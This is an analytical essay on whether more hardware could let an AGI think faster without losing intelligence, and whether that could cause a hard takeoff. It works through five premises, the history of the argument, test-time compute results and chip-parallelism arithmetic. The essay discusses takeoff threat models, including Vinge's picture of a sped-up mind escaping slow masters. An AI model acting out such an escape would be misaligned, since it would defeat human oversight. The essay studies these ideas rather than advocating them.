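# Whether more hardware can speed up an AGI without making it less intelligent, and what follows for a hard takeoff

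## The question and the argument behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do almost any intellectual task about as well as a skilled human. People who study the future of AI have disagreed for decades about what would happen after someone built one. Some expect years of gradual improvement, while others expect the system to far surpass human abilities within weeks or months. One argument for the faster outcome is that running the system on more computers could be enough to cause it.

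In the simplest version of the argument, an AGI does in a year the research that a capable scientist does in a year. Its owners then move it onto ten times as much hardware. The AGI now thinks ten times as fast and just as well, so it does the next year's worth of research in about 36 days and a decade's worth in twelve months. The owners have only bought, rented or reassigned machines, and nobody has found a better algorithm or trained a better model.

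That picture runs several separate claims together. Pulling them apart takes a few terms.

### The terms

Definitions of AGI vary in ways that matter here. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), the AI researchers Loosemore and Goertzel set a higher standard. They wrote that a system just clever enough to be a general household servant would not start an intelligence explosion, and they reserved the phrase "the first AGI" for a system that understands its own design and can compete with the best human minds. Thinking ten times as fast would help a household servant finish chores sooner, but it might let a scientist change what everyone else knows. The five-week picture therefore needs an AGI whose skills include research.

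The argument does not depend on any present system being an AGI. *A Definition of AGI* concluded in October 2025 that AI still lacked many core abilities. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the capabilities of leading systems "jagged" because they answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science yet struggle to count the objects in an image.

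"Takeoff" is the rise from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond humans. In a hard takeoff, that rise takes days to months, too fast for institutions to respond. In a soft takeoff, it takes years or decades. These ranges are approximate, and *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of this debate, also counts a rise lasting minutes as a hard takeoff. Many writers prefer the terms "fast" and "slow". The essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* warns that those terms may lead policy makers to confuse how smooth the rise will be with how soon it will come.

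The terms "training" and "inference" are used here as they are for language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Training is the long computation that determines what a model has learnt. Inference is running the finished model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines it as generating outputs from an input by applying the knowledge learnt in training. The hardware argument is about inference, with the same model running on more machines. More hardware for training might yield a better model, but that improvement would need a different explanation.

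A language model produces text one token (about three quarters of an English word) at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it. It writes out its reasoning the same way. Bengio and colleagues describe "inference-time scaling", in which developers let a model use more computing power on intermediate steps before it gives a final answer, and they report particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. At *s* tokens per second, a chain of thought of *N* tokens takes *N*/*s* seconds.

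The five-week picture is a claim about serial speed, the rate *s* at which one instance of a system carries out a single chain of thought. Throughput is the total work per second of all the instances together. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 instances of a model at 50 tokens per second each. The serial speed is 50 tokens per second and the throughput is 50,000. With twice the hardware, the operator could run 2,000 instances at 50 tokens per second or, if the engineering allows, 1,000 instances at 100. Throughput is 100,000 tokens per second either way, but a proof that requires a chain of a million tokens takes about five and a half hours in the first case and about two and three quarter hours in the second.

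### Five premises and a conclusion

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Added hardware raises the serial speed of one AGI.
2. The AGI stays as intelligent as it was.
3. Faster thought gives correspondingly faster results.
4. The owners can get the hardware within weeks or months, at a price that someone will pay.
5. The resulting gain is large enough to be a hard takeoff.

Conclusion: soon after someone builds the first AGI, more hardware alone can bring about a hard takeoff.

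The premises are claims of different kinds, and the conclusion suffers differently when one of them gives way.

Premise 1 is an engineering claim about chips, their memory and the links between them, and engineers can test it on existing models. If it were false, extra hardware would only let the owners run more copies of the AGI, and the conclusion would be a larger workforce rather than a faster mind. The premise might also hold only up to a limit. If adding chips stopped helping once the system ran four times as fast, the year of research would take 13 weeks, however many more chips the owners bought.

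Premise 2 raises both an engineering question and a conceptual one. Engineers can check whether the faster system gives the same answers as the original, or the same spread of answers when its output involves chance. Tests are less useful for deciding what "as intelligent" means. Loosemore and Goertzel distinguish faster operation from greater "depth of thought" but count both as increases in intelligence, because they think even human-level thinking would be more effective a thousand times faster. By their usage, the AGI on ten times the hardware has become more intelligent, though Premise 2 requires only that it has not become less so. A small loss of accuracy would weaken the conclusion a little. The argument would fail if the owners gained speed by switching to a smaller, less intelligent model, because the fast system would no longer be the AGI.

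Premise 3 extends the question beyond the machine to how research and other work get done. This is partly an economic question about what limits output when one input becomes abundant. Suppose the AGI spent half of its year waiting for experiments. Thinking ten times as fast would shorten only the other half, so the year's research would still take just under 29 weeks, or 26 weeks if thought were infinitely fast.

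Premise 4 is purely economic, and if it is false, the speedup would only be delayed. An AGI that had to wait six years for its chips would still become ten times faster, but the takeoff would be soft. The wait could also be very short if data centres already had enough hardware when the first AGI arrived (a "hardware overhang").

Premise 5 is mainly conceptual, because it depends on how large a gain counts as enough. Loosemore and Goertzel put an "explosion" at roughly 100 to 1,000 times the human level. If the upper figure came entirely from speed, an AGI could go from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. By that standard, a tenfold speed-up falls short and a hundredfold one just qualifies. They would count even a climb that took a century as an explosion of sorts, so their "explosion" need not be a hard takeoff. The choice of measure also matters, because a gain that looks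 modest in IQ points can look overwhelming in scientific results. *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence*, a page by the forecasting research group AI Impacts, offers a made-up case in which each doubling of hardware adds only twenty IQ points, yet twenty points above the cleverest human are enough to succeed in fields where thousands of scientists had failed. Without premise 5, the other four premises would still imply a sudden and valuable gain in speed, but institutions might have time to absorb it.

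Shortfalls also compound. Suppose ten times the hardware gives only six times the serial speed, and a fifth of the work consists of waiting for things that faster thinking can't speed up. The year of research then takes 52 × (0.2 + 0.8/6) weeks, or about 17. The gain is threefold instead of the predicted tenfold, even though neither premise has failed outright.

The futurist Anders Sandberg had already raised much of this in a different form when he asked an email list what would most limit how fast intelligence can amplify itself. Loosemore and Goertzel built their essay around his seven candidates. Bandwidth and speed-of-light signal delays bear on premise 1. The gathering of empirical information bears on premise 3, while economic growth, investment and the match between hardware needed and hardware available bear on premise 4. The remaining candidate, software complexity, matters little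 here because the argument requires hardly any new software. This is a large part of the argument's appeal, since someone who doubts that an AGI could redesign itself may still grant that its owners could buy it more chips.

### Where the argument comes from

The idea of runaway machine intelligence is usually traced to the statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he wrote that a machine far surpassing every human intellect could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good also responded to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since people could make human brains more easily by having children. Good granted that a machine of merely ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that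 "at double the cost" it could show ultraintelligence. He did not explain what the extra money would buy. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Solomonoff considered making copies. He estimated that about ten years after the first machine with human problem-solving ability, there could be ten thousand duplicates, together about as capable as the whole community of computer scientists. These artificial scientists would then make computing cheaper still, a process related to the speed explosion, in which faster AIs design faster hardware for themselves. Vernor Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), called a sped-up mind "weak superhumanity". He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly, and had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out over years of the prisoner's own time. But he suspected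 that speed alone was a lesser form of superhumanity, and doubted that a dog's mind run very fast would ever reach a human insight.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) gives the version of the argument closest to the five premises. He argued that even if all work on software stopped and the AIs learnt no new skills, hardware would double in speed after 18 months and the AIs would think twice as fast. A few more doublings would give "weak superintelligence", an intellect with roughly human abilities and far greater speed. At 18 months per doubling, a tenfold speed-up takes about five years, which makes it a soft takeoff. Bostrom assumed that the AI's owners would wait for faster chips rather than buy more of the chips they had, as they do in the five-week scenario. Processor speed and total computing power had until then risen together, so the difference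 was hardly noticeable. In a postscript of 2000 he noted that IBM's planned Blue Gene supercomputer would get its power from massive parallelism, not from dramatically faster processors, and that the two measures might diverge. Once they do, doubling the hardware doesn't necessarily double the speed, so premise 1 needs its own argument.

Between 2008 and 2014 the dispute turned to how abrupt the rise in AI's intelligence would be. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this on a blog in 2008. LessWrong's list of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting a hard takeoff includes large stocks of unused resources and the great difference that small genetic changes made between chimpanzees and humans. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) defined an intelligence explosion as a chain of events that leads "fairly rapidly" from human-level AI to systems far beyond humanity as a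 whole, which does not specify a pace. Loosemore and Goertzel thought the pace could depend on something as mundane as the kind of computer the first AGI used. If it needed a rare and costly supercomputer whose owners moved slowly, doubling its intelligence might take five years. If it ran on commodity hardware, a doubling might need only more machines and a modest number of software changes, and could take as little as two months. They thought the underlying process would be much the same in both cases, however different it looked to the public.

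Bostrom returned to the subject in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, describes a "crossover" in his model, after which most of the inputs to further growth come from the AI itself. The hardware argument can apply before any such point, since humans can buy and install the machines. It was less clear how the extra hardware would help. *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg's report on a talk he gave with Carl Shulman, lists three possibilities: an AI with more hardware might run faster, have greater intellectual power, or exist in more copies.

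## Speed, copies and quality of thought

Sandberg's three possibilities are easy to confuse because each lets the owners get more work out of the AGI in a week. One curve is enough to tell them apart. For a given system and type of problem, let *p*(*N*) be the chance that the system answers correctly after a chain of thought of *N* tokens. A system with serial speed *s* and a deadline *T* can generate *sT* tokens, so its chance of success is *p*(*sT*).

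A speed-up by a factor *k* changes that chance to *p*(*ksT*), because the system gets further along the same curve by the deadline. With *n* copies, each copy still succeeds with chance *p*(*sT*). If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*(*sT*))^*n*, but someone then has to pick out the right answer. A gain in quality of thought replaces the curve with a higher one, so the system solves more at the same *N*, perhaps including problems on which the old curve stayed at zero however long the chain.

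Bostrom's *Superintelligence* similarly divides systems far above human level into three forms. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, a speed superintelligence does what a human does but faster, a collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and a quality superintelligence carries out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot. The forms differ in "direct reach", the tasks each is especially good at, but have the same "indirect reach", because any of them could eventually produce the others.

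The hardware argument can start from much smaller gains than these. It also has to define quality of thought without reference to speed, which not every writer does. In *Quality superintelligence*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Pablo and Leo require a quality superintelligence to be at least as fast as a typical human mind. A machine that took a century to find a proof no human could ever find would not qualify, though its quality of thought would clearly be high.

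### A fast dog and a committee

More speed does not help a mind that has no chance of solving a problem. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge doubted that a sped-up dog would ever reach a human insight, but added that a cleverly rewired dog run at the same high speed might be different. The ordinary dog's curve for proving theorems is flat at zero, so *p*(*ksT*) is zero for every *k*, and a million copies of the dog do no better. Rewiring gives the dog a new curve, and speed then becomes useful. Hall (2007) similarly argued in *Self-improving AI* that chimpanzees will never build even a chimp-level AI, however long they work on it.

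An AGI can make at least some progress on almost everything a skilled human can do, so the dog example matters here only if there is also a limit to what human minds can achieve with more time. Hall thought there might be. He suggested that the average human mind could lie just below the level at which a mind can keep extending its own understanding without limit, and he put the requirement for a research scientist at an IQ of about 140. He wondered whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would "simply get a lot of work done" while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 took off. As he admitted, IQ is a weak measure here because the tests do not measure the ability to innovate, but the worry does not depend on IQ. Speed helps most when a mind keeps making progress with more time, and nobody knows how much progress a human mind would make in a second century of thought, because no human has lived that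 long.

A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any computer program by hand, and so solve whatever a more intelligent machine solves. In that sense every gap in quality is a gap in speed, but this fact is of little use. If a model performs 100 billion operations per token, a person doing one operation per second would need about 3,000 years for each token, and wouldn't have to understand any of it. "Given enough steps" therefore has to mean a number of steps that the system could plausibly take.

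A committee of copies is the opposite kind of hard case, since it can answer sooner than any of its members could alone. Take three jobs that would each keep one copy busy for a hundred hours:

- A hundred separate one-hour tasks. Ten copies finish in ten hours, exactly as one copy running ten times as fast would.
- A search in which each hour of work has a one per cent chance of turning up the answer. Ten copies need about ten and a half hours on average, which is nearly as good.
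- A proof in a hundred one-hour steps, each of which needs the result of the step before. Ten copies still take a hundred hours, and the faster system takes ten.

An outsider who saw only the separate tasks and the search could hardly tell copies from speed, but could tell them apart by looking at the proof. A committee counts as copies however quickly it answers, because no chain of thought inside it has become faster.

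*Superintelligence 5* suggests that a fast system can do at least as well as a comparable collective at anything, because it can do each member's work in turn and doesn't have to communicate with other members. Groups do bring varied knowledge and approaches, but according to the guide, a fast system could vary its own approach over time. Hall was less sure. He feared that a single mind might become set in its ways, even without human limits on memory and lifespan, whereas a community would include some mavericks. Copies of one AGI offer little protection against this, since they all start with the same habits.

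Human science gives another reason to doubt that research output would grow in proportion to the number of copies. A commenter on the reading-group guide claimed, without publishing the data there, that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. The commenter blamed limited attention, since researchers in a field can absorb only so many papers. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. One fast mind that reads and remembers everything might escape a limit on attention, but if easy discoveries are running out, it would face the same hard problems as everyone else.

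### The same-intelligence condition

The five-week picture holds only if the faster system is still the same mind. Suppose the original system, given an input *x*, returns the output *y* with probability *P*(*y*|*x*). The input consists of the question, the system's instructions, its memory and the number of tokens it may use. The faster system returns *y* with probability *Q*(*y*|*x*), and it meets the same-intelligence condition if *Q*(*y*|*x*) = *P*(*y*|*x*) for every *x* and *y*.

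Language models usually choose their tokens partly by chance, so two runs may differ in wording without breaching the condition, just as two runs of the original would. Some services now run a single model at several speeds, and their customers would want to know whether the condition holds.

Premise 2 is looser than the same-intelligence condition, since it only rules out a loss of intelligence. If a system answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60 per cent of the time, and its copies make independent errors, a majority vote of five copies is right 68 per cent of the time. This improvement breaks the same-intelligence condition, but premise 2 permits it.

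Whether the faster system is also more intelligent than the original depends on whether the measure of intelligence takes time into account. Suppose a system gets 45 of 60 exam questions right in an hour. A tenfold speed-up leaves its score at 45 if the exam is untimed, but raises it to 450 if the score is the number of correct answers per hour and there are enough questions.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI theorist Hutter (2012) asked whether the faster of two programs with the same inputs and outputs is more intelligent. The formal measure he favours, Υ, is an agent's expected performance averaged over all the environments it might face, with more weight on simpler ones, and ranges from zero to one. Speed alone does not affect Υ, because each environment waits for the agent's next move.

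Intuition partly supports measuring intelligence without counting speed, since humans, as Hutter put it, are "not faster but more intelligent than dogs". He still thought it hard to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence, because many AI programs give better answers the longer they run. Loosemore and Goertzel instead count faster thinking as greater intelligence. Either convention works, provided nobody counts the same gain twice, once as speed and again as intelligence.

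### Inside and outside a sped-up society

Hutter, whose article extends an analysis by the philosopher David Chalmers, imagined a society of software minds in a virtual world that receives more and more computing power. If the extra power speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice no change unless they can see the outside world, which appears to slow down. The people there seem slower to them "but not dumber". If the power is used instead for a larger world with more inhabitants, no individual thinks faster, but the society may produce more inventions per year.

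People outside the virtual world can record what happens in it and replay it in slow motion, with a growing lag, until their equipment can't keep up. Eventually the virtual world may look like noise to them, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random data. Hutter concluded that a speed explosion need not be an intelligence explosion, and that observers inside and outside might both miss an intelligence explosion.

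The conclusion about observers depends on a society that keeps to itself and speeds up almost without limit. The AGI in the five-week example does neither. If it thinks at ten times human speed, an observer needs ten days to follow one day of its thought, which is inconvenient but possible. The owners don't have to follow its thought. They want proofs and designs that people can use, and they can see a year's worth of these arrive in five weeks.

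A faster AGI would still have to wait for laboratories and suppliers working at their usual speed. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), a blog post, reproduces Bostrom's example of a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, which watches a friend's dropped teacup fall for several hours. A one-metre fall takes 0.45 seconds, so it would seem to last about 75 minutes. An AGI waiting for an experiment would be in a similar position.

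Hutter also considered an agent that speeds up while the world around it does not. The agent has more time to think about each observation but receives less information per hour of its own time. Its decisions become better reasoned but less well informed, and there may be a limit to how much thought a fixed amount of information can support. Sandberg (2018) likewise warned that fast decisions may be no better, since they may rest on little data. The same-intelligence condition does not solve this problem, because it guarantees only the same answers to the same inputs, and a system that decides sooner will often decide before later inputs arrive.

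### How speed becomes quality

Under a deadline, extra speed can look just like extra quality to anyone comparing the answers. At 50 tokens per second, a system with 20 minutes to answer can use 60,000 tokens. At ten times the speed it can use 600,000, and may use them to reason at greater length, to check and revise its work, or to make several fresh attempts.

How much better depends on the shape of the curve. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured one such curve on 456 hard competitive programming problems with a 36-billion-parameter model. The model wrote a program, judged it eight times, and revised it unless all eight verdicts were favourable, for up to sixteen rounds. The researchers also ran up to sixteen of these threads in parallel and submitted the program with the most favourable verdicts.

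| How the model used its tokens | Tokens per problem | Problems solved | Gain per doubling of tokens since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | about 60,000 | 34% | – |
| A few rounds of checking and revising | about 160,000 | 49% | 11 points |
| More rounds, up to the plateau | about 500,000 | 55% | 4 points |
| Sixteen threads of up to sixteen rounds | 7.6 million | 61% | 1.5 points |

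If the model produced all its tokens one after another, a version about eight times as fast could raise its score from 34 to 55 per cent in the time the original took for a single attempt. Reaching 61 per cent in that time would require either one system running about 127 times as fast or sixteen copies each running eight times as fast.

Zhang and colleagues also report a steadier trend, in which accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with every doubling of reasoning length. They measured it across successive stages of training, so the longer chains of reasoning came from better-trained models. The trend therefore does not show how much one unchanged model gains from more time.

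The levelling-off occurs partly because good answers are hard to recognise. When an early version of the model made eight attempts at each problem, at least one was correct on about 54 per cent of the problems, but the model selected a correct one on only 48 per cent when it judged the attempts itself.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, found that extra computation sometimes lowered scores. They gave five inexpensive models up to two or four times the budget of a single answer. In mathematics, choosing among three attempts raised scores by 4 points on average. In programming, it lowered them by 8.6 points, mostly because the model doing the choosing often returned no usable choice. Using the same candidates but selecting the program that passed the most public test examples raised scores by 6.8 points. On multi-step tasks in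 simulated apps, every method lowered the average score.

The same experiment shows that a difference in quality can remain even when the weaker model gets extra attempts. The best of the cheap models at mathematics, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, improved from 46 to 52 problems out of 60. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, solved 57 with one answer to each. Opus also completed 148 of the 160 app tasks, while no cheap model completed more than 82 by any method. There was no such gap in programming, where Flash solved 99 of 100 problems at the first attempt. A fourfold budget is a small test of what a hundredfold speed-up might do.

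*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes an inverted U in which accuracy rises with reasoning length, peaks and then declines. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted answers to a set of mathematics problems into tenths by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 93 per cent in the third and fourth tenths to 44 per cent among the longest answers, where Qwen3-30B-Thinking scored 84 per cent, a few points below its peak.

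Much of this decline reflects the difficulty of the problems, since harder problems produce longer chains. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compared chains that followed the same plan and differed only in wordiness. For models trained to reason, the link between length and accuracy nearly disappeared. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) examined chains still running after about 2,000 tokens. Accuracy among the unfinished chains fell over time only because the chains that finished early and left the group were disproportionately correct. The chains that continued became more accurate, by 8.5 points in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 20 points in one with 7 billion.

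Some of the harm from longer reasoning seems real, however. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports models that abandon correct answers as they reason further. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compared models trained to reason at different lengths and found the best accuracy at an intermediate length. As the reasoning grew longer, individual answers varied more, but the most common answer across many samples kept improving. This suggests that a vote among several long chains of reasoning would recover some of the lost accuracy.

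Extra speed is not a disadvantage even where long reasoning makes answers worse, because a fast system can stop at the point where a slow one would have stopped and give the same answer sooner. To give a better answer than the slow system, it has to know when to stop.

Whether those extra tokens help more in one chain or in many depends on the task. In *ParaThinker* (2025), a majority vote over 64 chains of 32,000 tokens each scored far higher than a single chain. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested long tasks in which a model has to carry out many steps in order, and found that voting among parallel answers helped only slightly, far less than step-by-step reasoning did. The programming problems fell in between. At 160,000 tokens, Zhang and colleagues got 49 per cent from successive revisions and 45 per cent from parallel attempts.

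### What another doubling of hardware is worth

AI Impacts asks more broadly how performance would change if roughly the same AGI software ran on more hardware. Suppose an AGI first matches a human when its hardware costs as much as a human does. If performance rises more than in proportion to hardware, doubling the hardware yields more than two humans' worth of work. The owners could then build a machine that costs 64 times as much as a person and is "almost incomparably better at thinking". They might also have started earlier, with a machine that cost a thousand times as much as a person and did a thousand times as much work.

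The group imagines a case in which each doubling of hardware adds twenty IQ points. Going from hardware *h*₀ to *h* then adds 20 × log₂(*h*/*h*₀) points, so ten times the hardware adds about 66 points and 64 times adds 120. Each doubling adds fewer IQ points per dollar than the one before, but the doubling that takes the system past the cleverest human might be worth more to science than all the earlier ones together.

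AI Impacts does not say whether the IQ points would come from faster thought or from a mind that can hold more information at once. Hall noted that at least some of the difference in IQ between people is a difference in speed. The distinction matters because a mind that can hold more information at once no longer meets the same-intelligence condition, even if the change is welcome.

The programming results above give one empirical curve, which flattens faster than a logarithm. But the curve gives every problem equal weight, and the problems solved only with the last few doublings may be the most valuable. AI Impacts had not investigated how an AGI would scale, but suggested studying how existing programs respond to more hardware, how brain size relates to intelligence within and between species, and which computations become possible only on larger machines.

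### Comparing machines with people

The ratio of clock rates between chips and neurons is almost no guide to how much faster than a human an AGI would think. *Superintelligence 5* puts an AGI's components at ten million times the speed of neurons. If its thinking were faster by the same ratio, it would do a century of human thinking in about five minutes. But a chip running at two billion cycles per second goes through 40 million cycles for every token if the model produces 50 tokens per second. The brain also makes up for its slow components by using very many of them at once.

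Tokens per second look more promising. Fifty tokens are about 37 words, so a model producing 50 tokens per second writes about fifteen times as fast as people ordinarily speak. But a token is not a fixed quantity of thought, as the chains with the same plan and different lengths showed, and people do much of their thinking without words. The programming problems again give a rough check. One attempt took the model about 60,000 tokens, which would take 20 minutes at 50 tokens per second. Contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics have five hours for three problems, or 100 minutes each, so by this comparison the model is about five times as fast. Even that estimate is generous, since only about a third of the model's single attempts succeed.

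A fair comparison of speed fixes a task and a standard of success, then divides the time a skilled human needs to reach that standard by the time the machine needs. The ratio will vary from task to task. Hall assumed a single ratio for everything in estimating that a human-level AI running a thousand times as fast as people could take a college course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks. Even a machine that only kept pace with a researcher hour for hour would get about four times as much done, because it would work 168 hours a week instead of 40.

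These difficulties disappear when we compare an AGI with the same AGI on more hardware. If the faster system meets the same-intelligence condition, it needs the same number of tokens on average for the same task, so generating ten times as many tokens per second cuts its thinking time to a tenth. Tokens per second are therefore the right measure for premise 1, even though they are a poor guide to how an AGI compares with a person.

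## When added hardware makes a single system faster

Premise 1 holds if extra chips let a single chain of thought produce more tokens per second. That depends on how much of the computation for each token the chips can do in parallel, and how much has to wait for an earlier result.

### Dividing a computation

Some jobs can be divided almost perfectly among many processors. One processor adding up a million numbers has to do 999,999 additions in a row. Half a million processors could add the numbers in pairs, add those sums in pairs, and finish after 20 rounds. Other jobs can hardly be divided at all, such as squaring a number, dividing the result by a large fixed number, keeping the remainder, and repeating the process on the remainder a million times. Each repetition needs the remainder from the one before, and for suitably chosen numbers nobody knows a shortcut, so a second processor would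 hardly help.

Most jobs are a mixture. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl described the consequence in 1967, and engineers now call it Amdahl's law. If a fraction *f* of a job's running time divides evenly among *n* processors and the rest does not divide, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

When 95 per cent of a job can be divided among processors, ten processors make it 6.9 times as fast and a hundred make it 16.8 times as fast. No number of processors can make it more than 20 times as fast, because the remaining 5 per cent still takes the same amount of time.

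John Gustafson, another computer scientist, answered in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on bigger jobs. If the divisible part of the job grows with the hardware, a hundred processors can do about 95 times as much work as one in the same time. The added processors increase throughput without increasing serial speed.

Amdahl's formula also assumes that dividing the work adds no time. Real processors have to exchange results, and the exchanges can take longer as the number of processors grows. A job may then run more slowly on a hundred processors than on twenty.

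### What it takes to produce one token

A language model is a stack of layers, each containing large grids of numbers called weights, which are set during training. Meta's Llama 3 70B (2024) has about 70 billion weights in 80 layers. To produce a token, the computer represents the latest token as a list of several thousand numbers and passes the list through the layers, multiplying it by one grid after another. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, counts four multiplications per layer that must happen in order. Two are part of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other two process the result.

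That makes 320 multiplications in a row for each token. Each token depends on the one before it, so one attempt at the programming problems described earlier, which takes about 60,000 tokens, requires some 19 million multiplications in sequence.

Extra hardware speeds up a model more readily when it is reading a long document than when it is writing a long argument. All the document's tokens exist at the start, so the chips can process many of them together.

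There is also plenty to divide inside each multiplication, since most of the arithmetic for one grid can happen at the same time. To see what chips gain by sharing it, it helps to start with a single chip, which has two things to do for each token:

- **Read the weights from memory.** At 16 bits (two bytes) each, the weights of Llama 3 70B take up 140 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip of the same period, reads up to 3.3 terabytes per second, so one pass over the weights takes 42 milliseconds.
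- **Do the arithmetic.** Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition, or 140 billion operations in all. The H100 can do about a million billion per second, so this takes 0.14 milliseconds.

Reading the weights takes 300 times as long as the arithmetic, so the top speed of a single chain is roughly the chip's memory bandwidth divided by the size of the weights. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, uses this rule to show that even the best chips with conventional high-bandwidth memory can't exceed a few tens of tokens per second on a 70-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights. By the same rule, an 8-billion-parameter model on a phone can generate at most about 19 tokens per second, even with its weights compressed to 4 bits each.

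Once a chip has read a weight, it can use it for many chains of thought at once. On the H100, about 300 chains can share each reading before the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. In a small example with sixteen grids on the older Nvidia A100, *How fast can we perform a forward pass* (Steinhardt, 2022) found that one input took 330 microseconds and 256 inputs together took about 400. Running more copies therefore adds little time, up to a point, but making one copy faster requires more memory bandwidth than a single chip has.

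Several chips can supply that bandwidth if each holds part of every grid. In Steinhardt's example, four chips divide a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights into quarters. Each half of the input list goes to two chips, which multiply it by their quarters of the grid. The chips then add up their partial results. The time per layer falls from 25 microseconds to about 6, a nearly fourfold speedup.

Steinhardt found that engineers could make the model much faster still by cutting the grids into even smaller blocks. If they let the chips' utilisation fall by a factor of *k*, the model would run *k*² times as fast. He estimated that a large cluster of A100s could run a model with 160 successive multiplications at about 0.7 milliseconds per token, or roughly 1,400 tokens per second. He knew that network delays would eventually end the trend but left them out of the *k*² rule. Erdil's analysis is mainly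 about those delays.

### The point at which more chips slow the model down

After each multiplication the chips hold partial sums, and every chip that needs the total has to wait for the others' sums. Engineers call this exchange an all-reduce. If *R* chips pass messages around a ring, combining the sums takes *R* − 1 hops and distributing the total takes another *R* − 1. Cutting the grids along both dimensions keeps the rings short, because each exchange then involves only about √*n* of the *n* chips.

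Erdil combined this delay with the reading time in a simple formula. Let *L* be the number of layers, *r* the number of exchanges per layer, *h* the time for one hop, *M* the size of the weights in bytes and *B* the memory bandwidth of one chip. The time per token on *n* chips is then

*T*(*n*) = 2*Lrh*(√*n* − 1) + *M*/(*nB*)

The first term is the time spent on messages, which rises with the number of chips. The second is the time spent reading weights, which falls because each chip reads a smaller share. Since the first term grows without limit and the second can't fall below zero, there must be some number of chips that gives the shortest time. To find it, set the slope of *T* to zero:

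*Lrh*/√*n* = *M*/(*n*²*B*)

Multiplying both sides by *n*² and dividing by *Lrh* gives *n*^(3/2) = *M*/(*BLrh*), so the best number of chips is

*n*\* = (*M*/(*BLrh*))^(2/3)

For Llama 3 70B on H100s, *M*/*B* is 42.4 milliseconds. With 80 layers, four exchanges per layer and one microsecond per hop, *Lrh* is 0.32 milliseconds. Their ratio is about 133, and raising it to the power of two thirds gives 26 chips.

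| Chips | Reading weights (ms) | Messages (ms) | Tokens per second | Speed-up over one chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 | 0 | 24 | – |
| 4 | 10.6 | 0.6 | 89 | 3.8× |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 235 | 10× |
| 100 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 162 | 6.9× |

The first row is hypothetical, because the model doesn't fit in an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. Ignoring that limit isolates the effect of dividing the work.

At first the gain is nearly proportional, and four chips give almost four times the speed. By 26 chips, the messages take longer than the reading. At 100 chips, the reading takes almost no time, but the model runs at about two thirds of its top speed. Taken literally, the formula implies that about 4,500 chips would run the model no faster than one.

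An owner with a hundred chips could avoid this slowdown by running three copies at 235 tokens per second each, with 22 chips left over. Erdil also notes that large groups of chips would switch from a ring to a tree of connections, which needs fewer successive hops, so speed would fall more slowly than the formula implies. The chips could also reach a higher peak speed by loading the next weights into their own small, fast memory while they wait for messages. About 35 chips together have enough of this memory for a whole layer. If the loading and waiting overlapped perfectly, those chips would reach about 320 tokens per second instead of 230, though the messages would take just as long.

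In the five-week example, the possible speedup depends on how many chips the AGI starts with. A system that started on one chip could just about become ten times as fast by using 26. One that started on four could only go from 89 to 235 tokens per second, about 2.6 times as fast, so its year of research would take 20 weeks no matter how many more H100s its owners installed.

### Measured delays and idealised ones

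Erdil also built a fuller model than the simple formula, using delays from Nvidia's communication software. In this model, starting an exchange takes 6.8 microseconds before any data travels, each extra chip in the same machine adds 1.2 microseconds, and each doubling of the number of machines adds another 10 microseconds. Starting each computation takes a further 4 microseconds. The model also accounts for the time to read stored information about earlier tokens and the limited capacity of the links.

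The table below gives the results for H100s. The first speed column shows setups that balance speed against cost roughly as the market did at the time, and the second shows the fastest possible setups regardless of cost. Both assume speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check.

| Model | Economical speed in tokens per second (chips) | Fastest speed in tokens per second (chips) |
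|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 8-bit weights | 107 (7) | 189 (24) |
| Mixtral 8x22B, 16-bit | 128 (23) | 199 (125) |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 8-bit | 61 (8) | 122 (48) |
| DeepSeek-V3, 8-bit | 116 (54) | 215 (14) |
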